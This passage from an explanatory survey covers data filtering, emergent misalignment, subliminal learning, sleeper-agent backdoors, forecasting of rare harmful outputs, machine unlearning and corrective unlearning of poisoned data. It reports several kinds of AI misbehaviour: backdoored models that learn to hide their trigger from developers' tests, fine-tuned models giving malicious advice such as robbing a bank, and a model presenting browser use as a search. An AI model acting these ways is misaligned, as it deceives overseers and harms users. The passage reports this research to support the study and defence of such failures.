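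The two studies seem to give opposite advice about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because the filters are meant to prevent different things. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest. But a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without having seen many examples, because neither needs special knowledge, and some examples may help it recognise what to avoid. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results and suggests that filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against bad conduct.

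To improve a model's behaviour, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's pretraining text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse, while extra documents about good behaviour cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

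### Behaviours that the training data do not show

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of bad advice, including medical, legal and financial advice. Training on any of the sets of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the matching sets of correct advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

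A filter that searched the car advice for bank robberies would have found nothing. A filter for wrong advice might have missed the subtle errors, which caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Leaving out the whole dataset would have prevented the behaviour, but only a developer who already suspected the car advice would think to do that.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most influential, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a persona the model could already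 produce.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. Deleting such stories would be drastic, because a model that had learned nothing about villains couldn't summarise a crime novel or recognise a swindler.

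It is less clear how often fine-tuning on ordinary human writing causes broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw it with human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. They found that both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and that the lowest-rated caused more. The effect varied a lot between test questions, with average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99, so a developer who tested only the questions near 99 would have seen no problem.

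Subliminal learning is harder still to catch with a filter, because the data may contain nothing objectionable. In the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any sequence that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquires the trait anyway. As *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains, the standard control is a second student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The difference between the two students measures how much of the behaviour comes from the teacher's trait, much like a behaviour score.

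If a developer can't tell from their content which examples cause a behaviour, they might measure each example's influence on it instead. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using influence functions and two simpler measures on three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one model, fine-tuning on only the 30% of number sequences with the highest estimated influence produced the full preference for dogs. Removing the most influential sequences could bring the preference below its level before fine-tuning. The same method worked less well on that model for a preference for elephants, and on the largest model, scores for whole sequences were mostly no better than chance.

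Scoring individual tokens was more reliable. Two teachers with different preferences write almost the same numbers, and the few tokens where they differ, about 10% of the data, account for most of the effect. Training without those tokens was usually the best defence. But finding them requires other teachers for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily build those.

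Subliminal learning also has limits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the data were faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, and only two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, while two passed weakly and one not at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small add-on modules, and disappears when fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. If so, it is less of a concern for pretraining. The evidence for emergent misalignment covers more models and training methods, including reinforcement learning, so it is the stronger reason to doubt that deleting visible examples of a behaviour is enough.

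### Why training on typical cases can miss a rare behaviour

A developer can train the finished model to behave well instead of searching the data. But if the model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 prompts, a safety training set of 20,000 random prompts will include about two that bring out the behaviour. The model already answers the rest acceptably, so training has little to correct.

The linear classifier from Manoj and Blum's theory is an extreme case, because training on clean photographs doesn't weaken its backdoor at all unless the method also shrinks unused weights. The backdoor is the term cu in the weights w* + cu, where u is a direction in which normal photographs have no component. Each training step adds a multiple of the current photograph to the weights, so it leaves c unchanged. In real networks, different behaviours share weights, so clean training can slowly weaken a backdoor,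 as Souly and colleagues found.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to act maliciously. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the developers' test prompts but still acted maliciously when the real trigger appeared.

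Later work has been more successful at removing planted behaviours. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it erased almost all of the rest. When a model had several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also cleared 52 of 60 others, possibly because the backdoors share some internal mechanisms. However, the models' middle layers still showed signs of detecting the original trigger, so the method may have disconnected the response without removing everything the model had learned.

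*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) looks for the direction in which a trigger shifts the model's internal activity and edits the weights directly to suppress that direction. The tests cover two models with about 4 billion parameters and include triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*.

Emergent misalignment is much easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Such a model misbehaves on ordinary questions, so training on ordinary examples can correct it, even though the insecure code did not show the broader misbehaviour. With a backdoor, the poisoned data plainly show the behaviour, but ordinary prompts never trigger it. How easily a developer can delete the cause of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how easily later training can correct the behaviour.

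### Testing for a behaviour that rarely occurs

A developer also needs to know whether the removal worked. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random tests all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 10,000 prompts:

| Random test prompts | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

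If a harmful behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 responses, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would show it about 100 times daily. A developer who runs 1,000 tests after trying to remove it has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures even if the removal did nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that ordinary users never type, running more random tests will not reveal it.

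A model may also behave harmfully in only a small share of its answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

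Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. For example, if a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 under the copy and 1 in 10,000 under the original, it gets a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts.

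### Forecasting from prompts that did not fail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a set of test prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to bring out a harmful behaviour. They measure the probability p that each test prompt brings out the behaviour, then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts. Measuring p is useful even when no answer in the test is bad, because a prompt with p = 0.01 is closer to failure than one with p = 0.00001.

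Their method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has p = 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.01. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, a factor of 2/3. It should then fall to 1.33 for 10,000 prompts (p = 0.046) and 0.89 for 100,000 (p = 0.13). So researchers who test 1,000 prompts and find no p above 0.01 can forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

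Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt for misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a deployed model may receive millions of times as many prompts as a typical test set contains. They drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source.

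Even with a common source, the forecast can fail if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about 100. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models tested. This is analogous to the long-tail problem in Feldman's work, since common cases may carry little information about rare ones, but Feldman's theorem concerns what a model must learn, not what a tester can infer.

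Replaying real conversations gives a more realistic set of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an existing OpenAI model and had a new model write the next answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted rates with those observed after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and observed 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments,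 such as in how online tools behave. The method is also unsuited to behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI.

Other methods search for the rare cases directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those that bring out the most extreme behaviour, generates variations of them, and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, the prompts left after four rounds represent about 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. However, its prompts come from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

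Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. To keep the model from becoming more dangerous, they use only the changes that lower an input's risk. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to protect a password, and by a factor of about 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. The worst-case risk also fell in both. The method only works if the dangerous kind of input appears somewhere in the large collection, so a developer would still need at least a few examples of it.

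## Why memorized examples are hard to unlearn

Suppose the bird club knows which photograph it wants to remove but can't afford to retrain the model. The photograph's memorization score roughly indicates how hard unlearning will be, because it equals the drop in accuracy on that photograph that unlearning should cause. For a feeder pigeon, the club could leave the model as it is. For the foggy heron, an unlearning method has to cause a large drop in accuracy on one picture without changing the model's answers to others.

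### Matching the retrained model

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. From each collection they built three forget sets of 3,000 pictures: those with the lowest memorization scores, those closest to 0.5, and those with the highest. For each set, they retrained a model without those pictures as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models correctly labelled 99.7% of the least memorized pictures, 73.6% of the middle set and 23.4% of the most memorized. On CIFAR-100, only 2.6% of the most memorized pictures were labelled correctly.

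An unlearned model should match the baseline on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. Zhao and colleagues combine all three in a "tug-of-war" score,

score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test),

where each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the baseline. A perfect match scores 1. The original CIFAR-10 model, before any unlearning, labels all of the most memorized pictures correctly, so d_forget is 1 − 0.234 = 0.766. It matches the baseline on the retain set and differs by about 0.014 on the test set, which gives 0.234 × 1 × 0.986, or 0.23. On the least memorized pictures, the same untouched model scores 0.99.

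The table compares this with eight unlearning methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, least memorized | CIFAR-10, most memorized | CIFAR-100, least memorized | CIFAR-100, most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tune: train further on the retain set only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| L1-sparse: the same, while pushing weights towards zero | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
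| NegGrad: raise the loss on the forget set | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| NegGrad+: raise it there and lower it on the retain set | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB: imitate the original model on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Influence unlearning: estimate the effect of removal and subtract it | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Random-label: train on random labels for the forget set | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
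| SalUn: the same, but change only the most relevant weights | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Six of the eight methods did worse on the most memorized pictures in both collections. The other two, which use false labels, did better on the most memorized pictures of CIFAR-10, but not of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, these two methods lower accuracy sharply even where the baseline's accuracy is high. SalUn cut accuracy on the least memorized pictures to 81%, far below the baseline's 99.7%. The same tendency brought accuracy on the most memorized pictures down to 32%, fairly close to the baseline's 23%, while the six other methods left it between 44% and 85%.

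Forgetting too much may also be bad for privacy. A membership inference attack guesses whether an example was in the training data, in this case from how confident the model is about it. After SalUn had unlearned the least memorized CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack classified 96% of them as never having been in the training set. The figure was only 1% for the model retrained without them, because a model is usually confident about ordinary pictures even if it never trained on them. Someone who noticed that the unlearned model was unusually unsure about these pictures might guess that their owners had asked for deletion.

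### Entangled pictures

A forget set can also be hard to unlearn because the model represents its pictures much like the ones it should keep. Zhao and colleagues call this entanglement. They take the list of numbers that the network computes for each picture just before its final layer, and calculate

entanglement = (spread within the retain set + spread within the forget set) / (separation between the two sets).

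Each set's spread is the average squared distance from its own mean, and the separation is the average squared distance of the two means from the overall mean. A high value means the two sets occupy much the same region.

Zhao and colleagues built three more forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium and high entanglement. Every method scored worse at high entanglement than at low. On CIFAR-10, Random-label fell furthest, from 0.77 to 0.44, while SCRUB fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. They suggest that when a picture in the forget set has a close neighbour in the retain set, teaching the network a false label for that picture also changes its answer for the neighbour.

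This test does not separate entanglement from memorization very well. On CIFAR-10, the average memorization score was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set and 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. The original model's tug-of-war score also fell from 0.94 to 0.76 between these sets, so part of the drop was there before any unlearning method was applied. By contrast, of the three sets chosen by memorization score, the most memorized was the hardest to unlearn even though it had the lowest entanglement, so entanglement can't explain that result.

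### Splitting the forget set

Real deletion requests will usually mix common and rare examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined 1,000 pictures from each memorization level into one forget set and compared unlearning it all at once, in three random parts, and in three parts sorted by memorization score.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | All at once | Three random parts | Three sorted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
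| Fine-tune | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| L1-sparse | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Sorting helped all four methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random splitting mostly made results worse, so working in smaller steps does not by itself explain the gain. The best result on CIFAR-10, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorized pictures alone, applying Fine-tune to the middle ones and applying SalUn to the most memorized.

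Sorting by memorization score is impractical, because computing the scores took roughly a thousand times as long as retraining once. Zhao and colleagues offer a faster substitute, the model's confidence in the correct label averaged over training. It tracks the memorization score closely, and computing it takes 8% to 17% as long as retraining. Sorting by this substitute still raised Fine-tune's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.73 to 0.93.

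A second obstacle, harder to overcome, is that developers who use unlearning to avoid retraining have no retrained model to compare with. In these experiments, the researchers adjusted each method's settings at every step until its accuracy came close to that of a retrained model, so the scores probably show what the methods can do under favourable conditions.

### Can memorization make forgetting easier?

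A theoretical analysis from February 2026 seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study methods like NegGrad+, which lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Training has left the model at a low point of the loss, and they ask whether these updates will move it away. Near the low point, each update multiplies the model's displacement w by a random matrix,

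w_new = [I − η(1 − α)H_retain + ηαH_forget] w,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, α is the weight given to forgetting, and each H describes how sharply the loss curves for the examples in the current batch. If the expected squared size of w grows without limit, the model escapes and unlearning counts as a success. If w shrinks back to zero, unlearning has failed.

The outcome of unlearning depends on coherence, Chang and Khanna's term for how far the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. When the forget set and the retain set are coherent, raising the loss on the first while lowering it on the second largely cancels out, and the model's weights stay where they are. The weights move away more easily if the two sets are incoherent.

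The analysis studies memorization with a simple data model in which every example contains a shared signal and its own random noise. If the signal is weak, a small network fits the training data by memorizing the noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so coherence is low and the model is easy to dislodge from its trained state. However, the theorem gives only upper bounds on coherence, and the bounds for very weak and very strong signals differ by at most a factor of two. These bounds suggest but do not prove that coherence itself is always lower when its bound is lower.

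Chang and Khanna also added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, which forces a network to memorize more, and then unlearned a tenth of the training set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 2.

The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues is mostly about what counts as success. Chang and Khanna ask whether the model leaves its old solution, while Zhao and colleagues ask whether it arrives at the retrained one. NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10 shows how both can be right:

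| Forget set | Drop in accuracy from NegGrad+ | Drop from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Least memorized | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Most memorized | 51.6 points | 76.6 points |

The model's accuracy on memorized pictures fell much further, but it had much further to fall to match the baseline, and it stopped well short. Zhao and colleagues tuned the method separately for each forget set, so the table doesn't show which pictures are easier to unlearn under identical settings. For a developer who wants to honour a deletion request, the relevant test is whether the model matches the baseline, and memorized examples are harder to unlearn by that test.

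### Evidence from language models

There is much less evidence on language models. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, to translate between English and German. They measured memorization of a text as the log-probability the model gives it when trained with it, minus the log-probability when trained without it. They then made the model unlearn a set of texts, the forget set, by raising its loss on those texts alone.

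Unlearning did more damage to the model's overall performance when the examples were more strongly memorized, or when a model trained without them predicted them poorly. The image results showed the same trend, in much smaller models and on a different task, although T5-base is itself still tiny compared with current chatbots.

Texts unlike the rest of the training data also took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning them hardly reduced translation quality. When the model unlearned ordinary translation examples, quality fell quickly, even though a model that had never seen those examples translated about as well as the original. Unlearning the targets also made the model unlearn similar examples in its training data. Entanglement would produce the same pattern, since unusual text shares less with the text that the model should keep.

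Baluta and colleagues also propose a way to judge unlearning when no retrained model is available. They find texts that are similar to the forgotten one but were never in the training data, and use the original model's predictions on them to estimate a retrained model's predictions on the forgotten text. In their tests, this worked about as well as comparing with an actual retrained model. The method depends on finding suitable similar texts, which is hardest for the rare texts that a model is most likely to memorize.

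### What repeated deletion does to the examples that remain

When a developer removes the most memorized examples and trains again, the new model memorizes examples that were previously less exposed. Carlini and colleagues described this in 2022 as a "privacy onion effect", because removing one layer of memorized examples exposes another.

Deleting one example can raise another's score, because the score measures how much the model's output on an example depends on having trained on it. If the bird club has two similar photographs of a heron in fog, both have low scores. When one member asks the club to delete one of them, the other becomes the only foggy heron in the data, and its score may rise sharply. The model now depends on that photograph, and an attacker may find it easier to tell that it was in the training set, even though its owner did nothing.

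A club that handles a steady stream of deletion requests therefore can't measure the scores once and rely on them afterwards. It also has to be careful about leaving the model unchanged when an example has a low score, even though that is the easiest treatment. Suppose the data contain ten nearly identical photographs of a rare duck, and their owners ask for deletion one after another. Each photograph has a score near zero as long as the others remain, so the club could decide each time that no change is needed. After the tenth request, the model still recognises the duck, but a model retrained without all ten photographs would not. Whether the club can ignore a request therefore depends on all the deletions requested so far, including those it ignored.

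Later deletions can also change the results of earlier ones. When Zhao and colleagues applied SalUn to the sorted parts in turn, it first pushed accuracy on the least memorized pictures too low, and the later steps brought it back up. The change was an improvement in this case, but it shows that a result can change after the developer has checked it. The order of deletion also affected privacy. On the membership inference test, SalUn came within 3 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 baseline when it started with the least memorized pictures, but was 22 points away when it started with the most memorized. For NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, starting with the most memorized pictures was slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the onion effect may be involved, but they did not test this.

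### Unlearning without the retain set

Most of the better methods in the first table use the retain set to repair damage. A developer may not have that set, for instance because a licence has expired or another company trained the model. Forget-only unlearning uses only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this can't be done reliably for some learning algorithms.

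One of their examples is a threshold learner, which separates two classes with a single cut-off. Suppose the club sorts birds into "small" and "large" by wingspan, and the learner puts the cut-off halfway between the widest small bird and the narrowest large one. Here are two possible training sets, with wingspans in centimetres:

| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Small birds | 100 | 100 |
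| Large birds | 102 and 103 | 102 and 180 |
| Cut-off after training | 101 | 101 |
| Cut-off after retraining without the 102 cm bird | 101.5 | 140 |

In both cases, a forget-only method receives a cut-off of 101 and a request to delete the 102 cm bird. It cannot determine which training set the model came from, so it must return the same new cut-off for both. A cut-off of 101.5 would be badly wrong for B, and one midway between the two correct cut-offs would be off by about 19 cm in each case.

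The method can't even be used to determine whether the bird was memorized, because the memorization score depends on the rest of the data, which isn't available to the method. The bird's score is 0 in A, where the retrained model still labels it "large", and 1 in B, where the retrained model labels it "small".

Allowing unlearning to be approximate helps only to a limited extent. Radić and colleagues let the method add random noise to its output, but require that when it has nothing to delete, it returns a model close to the one it was given. (Without this condition, a method that always returned the same useless model would pass.) Suppose its output is close to the given model 99% of the time. When it starts from the retrained model, whether that is 101.5 or 140, it then misses the right neighbourhood at most 1% of the time. But a forget-only method produces the same distribution of outputs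 for A and B, and no output can be in both neighbourhoods, so for at least one of them it must miss at least half the time. The probability of a miss is therefore at least 50% when the method has to delete, compared with at most 1% when it starts from the retrained model. In the strictest version of the guarantee, such ratios can be at most e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, so ε must be at least log 50, or about 3.9. The more precise the method is when it has nothing to delete, the larger ε has to be.

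The same problem arises with models other than cut-offs. The lists −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. After deleting two zeros from each, the medians are −10 and 10, which is as far apart as two values between −10 and 10 can be. Radić and colleagues give a similar example for a standard linear classifier (the hard-margin support vector machine), where deleting one example can leave the two retrained models arbitrarily far apart.

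They also prove that such collisions exist for every learner that minimizes the number of training mistakes, provided that a limited number of examples can single out any model in its class. But the forget set in that proof makes up most of the data, so the result is less relevant to ordinary requests to delete a few examples.

### Storing more in order to forget

A model could avoid these collisions by storing more about its training data, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much more. In their theorem, "memorization" means the information the trained model contains about the dataset, which differs from the memorization score.

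Take a line with N possible positions, divide it into n equal stretches, and place one training example at random in each. The examples at the left end are "small" and the rest are "large". This time the learner simply returns the position of the leftmost large example. That example could be at any of N/n positions within its stretch, so an ordinary trained model contains

log(N/n) bits

about the data. Now suppose that the developer wants to support any request to delete m examples, where m is at most n/2. A request might remove the first large example, or the first two, and so on up to the first m. Each of these exposes a different example as the new leftmost one, at a position that the others do not reveal. The model has to be ready for all m possibilities, so it must contain on the order of

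m log(N/n) bits.

With 1,000 examples and 1,024 positions in each stretch, the ordinary model contains 10 bits. Supporting the exact deletion of any 100 examples takes at least 1,000 bits, and supporting the deletion of any 500 takes at least 5,000, which is half of all the information in the dataset. Even if the method may return the wrong cut-off one time in ten, supporting 100 deletions still takes about 850 bits.

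Radić and colleagues construct a regression problem in which every category has equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, so all the fitted coefficients are zero whatever the size of each category, and ordinary training stores nothing. When one +1 example is deleted, the correct new coefficient depends on how many examples its category had. Supporting exact deletion of even a single example therefore takes at least 0.2 bits of storage for every example in the training set.

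People ask for deletion because they don't want a model to hold on to their data, but honouring their requests reliably requires the developer to store more information. The developer has to keep the retain set, keep records from training, or build a model that stores more about everyone in case some of them request deletion. Each option leaves the developer with extra information to protect from theft.

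Differential privacy can avoid the need for unlearning by limiting how much any one example influences the model during training. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with a strong enough guarantee needs no change when one person asks for deletion. As with poisoned examples, the guarantee weakens as the number of deletions grows. Limiting each example's influence also means the model learns less from useful rare examples.

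The theorems leave open whether forget-only unlearning can work for large neural networks. These models store a great deal of information about their training data. That information might be enough to reconstruct what retraining would have produced, but nobody has shown how to extract it for this purpose. Radić and colleagues leave the calculation for modern architectures to later work. They also note that several forget-only methods for language models are designed for an easier goal than matching a retrained model, such as stopping the model from reciting a given text. The theorems' bounds don't apply to such goals.

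### Undoing examples and removing abilities

All of this concerns deleting listed examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Untraining covers users' deletion requests and corrections of mislabelled examples, but usually not removing dangerous knowledge or a style of drawing, because in those cases the listed examples are only a sample of the relevant training data.

Untraining specific examples can be much easier than removing an ability. If the club lists 50 photographs of feeder pigeons, untraining them requires almost no change to the model, but making the app unable to recognise pigeons would require a large one. Low memorization scores therefore predict that untraining will be easy, but not that removing an ability will be. An ability that many examples support may be especially hard to remove because it doesn't depend on any single one.

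Untraining and removing knowledge also require different tests. Membership inference can show that the 50 photographs have left no trace, but the app may still retain all its knowledge of pigeons. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a similar case in which unlearning stopped a language model from producing a particular text, but the model could still paraphrase it. This is the correct outcome for untraining if a model retrained without that text could also produce the same content, but it is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge.

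The tug-of-war results and the forget-only theorems both use retraining without the listed examples as their standard, so they apply to untraining. They apply to removing an ability only if the forget set contains every training example of it, because the two tasks are then the same. Chang and Khanna's analysis doesn't fit either definition exactly, since it covers only whether a model leaves its old solution. But its prediction that widely shared patterns are hard to remove is more relevant to abilities than to single examples.

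In Baluta and colleagues' experiment, unlearning a sample also made the model unlearn similar examples from the training data, but had almost no effect on similar examples it had never seen. If this holds more widely, raising the loss on a few examples of a behaviour could remove the model's fit to its training data while leaving much of the behaviour in new situations.

For the most general abilities, even the goal of unlearning is unclear. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in pictures. Nearly every photograph helps teach a model this ability, so there is no sensible set of examples to leave out of the baseline, and their definition does not apply.

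### Losing the accuracy that an example provided

Untraining a memorized example can also change the model's answers to other pictures. Untraining the cat labelled "chair" leaves those answers the same or improves them, but untraining the foggy heron makes the model worse at recognising other herons in fog.

Correct unlearning involves that loss. When Feldman and Zhang retrained a classifier without a group of useful memorized pictures, its accuracy on the matching test pictures fell sharply. A perfect unlearning method would have to produce the same drop. The tug-of-war score reflects this by penalizing a model for being either more or less accurate than the baseline.

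Overall test accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the loss. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, retraining without the 3,000 most memorized pictures lowered accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points on both collections, which is within the margin of error. Most test pictures don't depend on any of those 3,000, so a large drop in accuracy on a few rare kinds of picture barely changes the average.

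A better unlearning method can't preserve the accuracy that came from the deleted photograph, since a model that still recognises herons in fog because of that photograph has not unlearned it. To keep the accuracy, the club could ask another member for a photograph of a heron in fog and train on that instead.

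## Unlearning poisoned data

Suppose the bird club discovers, after training its app, that somebody slipped pictures with a blue star into the training set. Fixing the app differs from honouring a member's deletion request in two ways. The club has probably found only some of the poisoned pictures, and the app has to both forget those and stop answering "heron" to starred pictures it has never seen. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this task corrective unlearning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*.

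They judge a method by its accuracy on the affected inputs, measured against the true labels, and on all other inputs. The model should label a starred pigeon "pigeon", so a method that only randomizes the model's answers on known poison has failed. Successful unlearning should also make the model more accurate, whereas deleting the foggy heron makes it less accurate. Membership inference is the wrong test because nobody needs to hide that the poison was once in the data.

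### Retraining with half the poison still in the data

Complete retraining is the ideal way to meet a deletion request, but it may not remove a backdoor, because the remaining data still contain any poisoned examples the developer missed. If the attacker planted 500 examples and the developer found half of them, a retrained model would still learn from the other 250, and 250 were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models.

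Goel and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures (1% of the training set), each with a small white patch and a false label. Retraining brought no improvement until they had identified at least 80% of these pictures, leaving at most 100 undetected. They saw similar trends with only 100 poisoned pictures in total, so well under 100 undetected pictures may be enough to keep this trigger working.

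The more poison there is, the larger the share of it a developer has to find. If up to T leftover poisoned examples are harmless and the attacker planted P, the developer must find at least a share of 1 − T/P before retraining works. With T = 100, that means 80% of 500 examples but 98% of 5,000. A report that "90% of the poison has been removed" is therefore not very informative without the number of examples that remain.

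The known poisons might help a developer find the others. Goel and colleagues point out that this depends on how many are known, how many numbers describe each example, and how complicated the manipulation is. Results from learning theory suggest that finding the others may be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is hard to spot. The experiments by Goel and colleagues assume that the known poisons are a random sample, as they would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the data. A filter is more likely to find the most conspicuous poisons, which may be less useful for finding the rest.

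*Corrective Machine Unlearning* drew attention to the problem in 2024, and it remains unsolved. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes corrective unlearning as harder when a smaller share of the poisoned data has been identified. Triantafillou and colleagues list as open questions how large that share has to be, and when a developer should look for more poison rather than rely on the unlearning method to generalize.

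### Wrong labels and triggers

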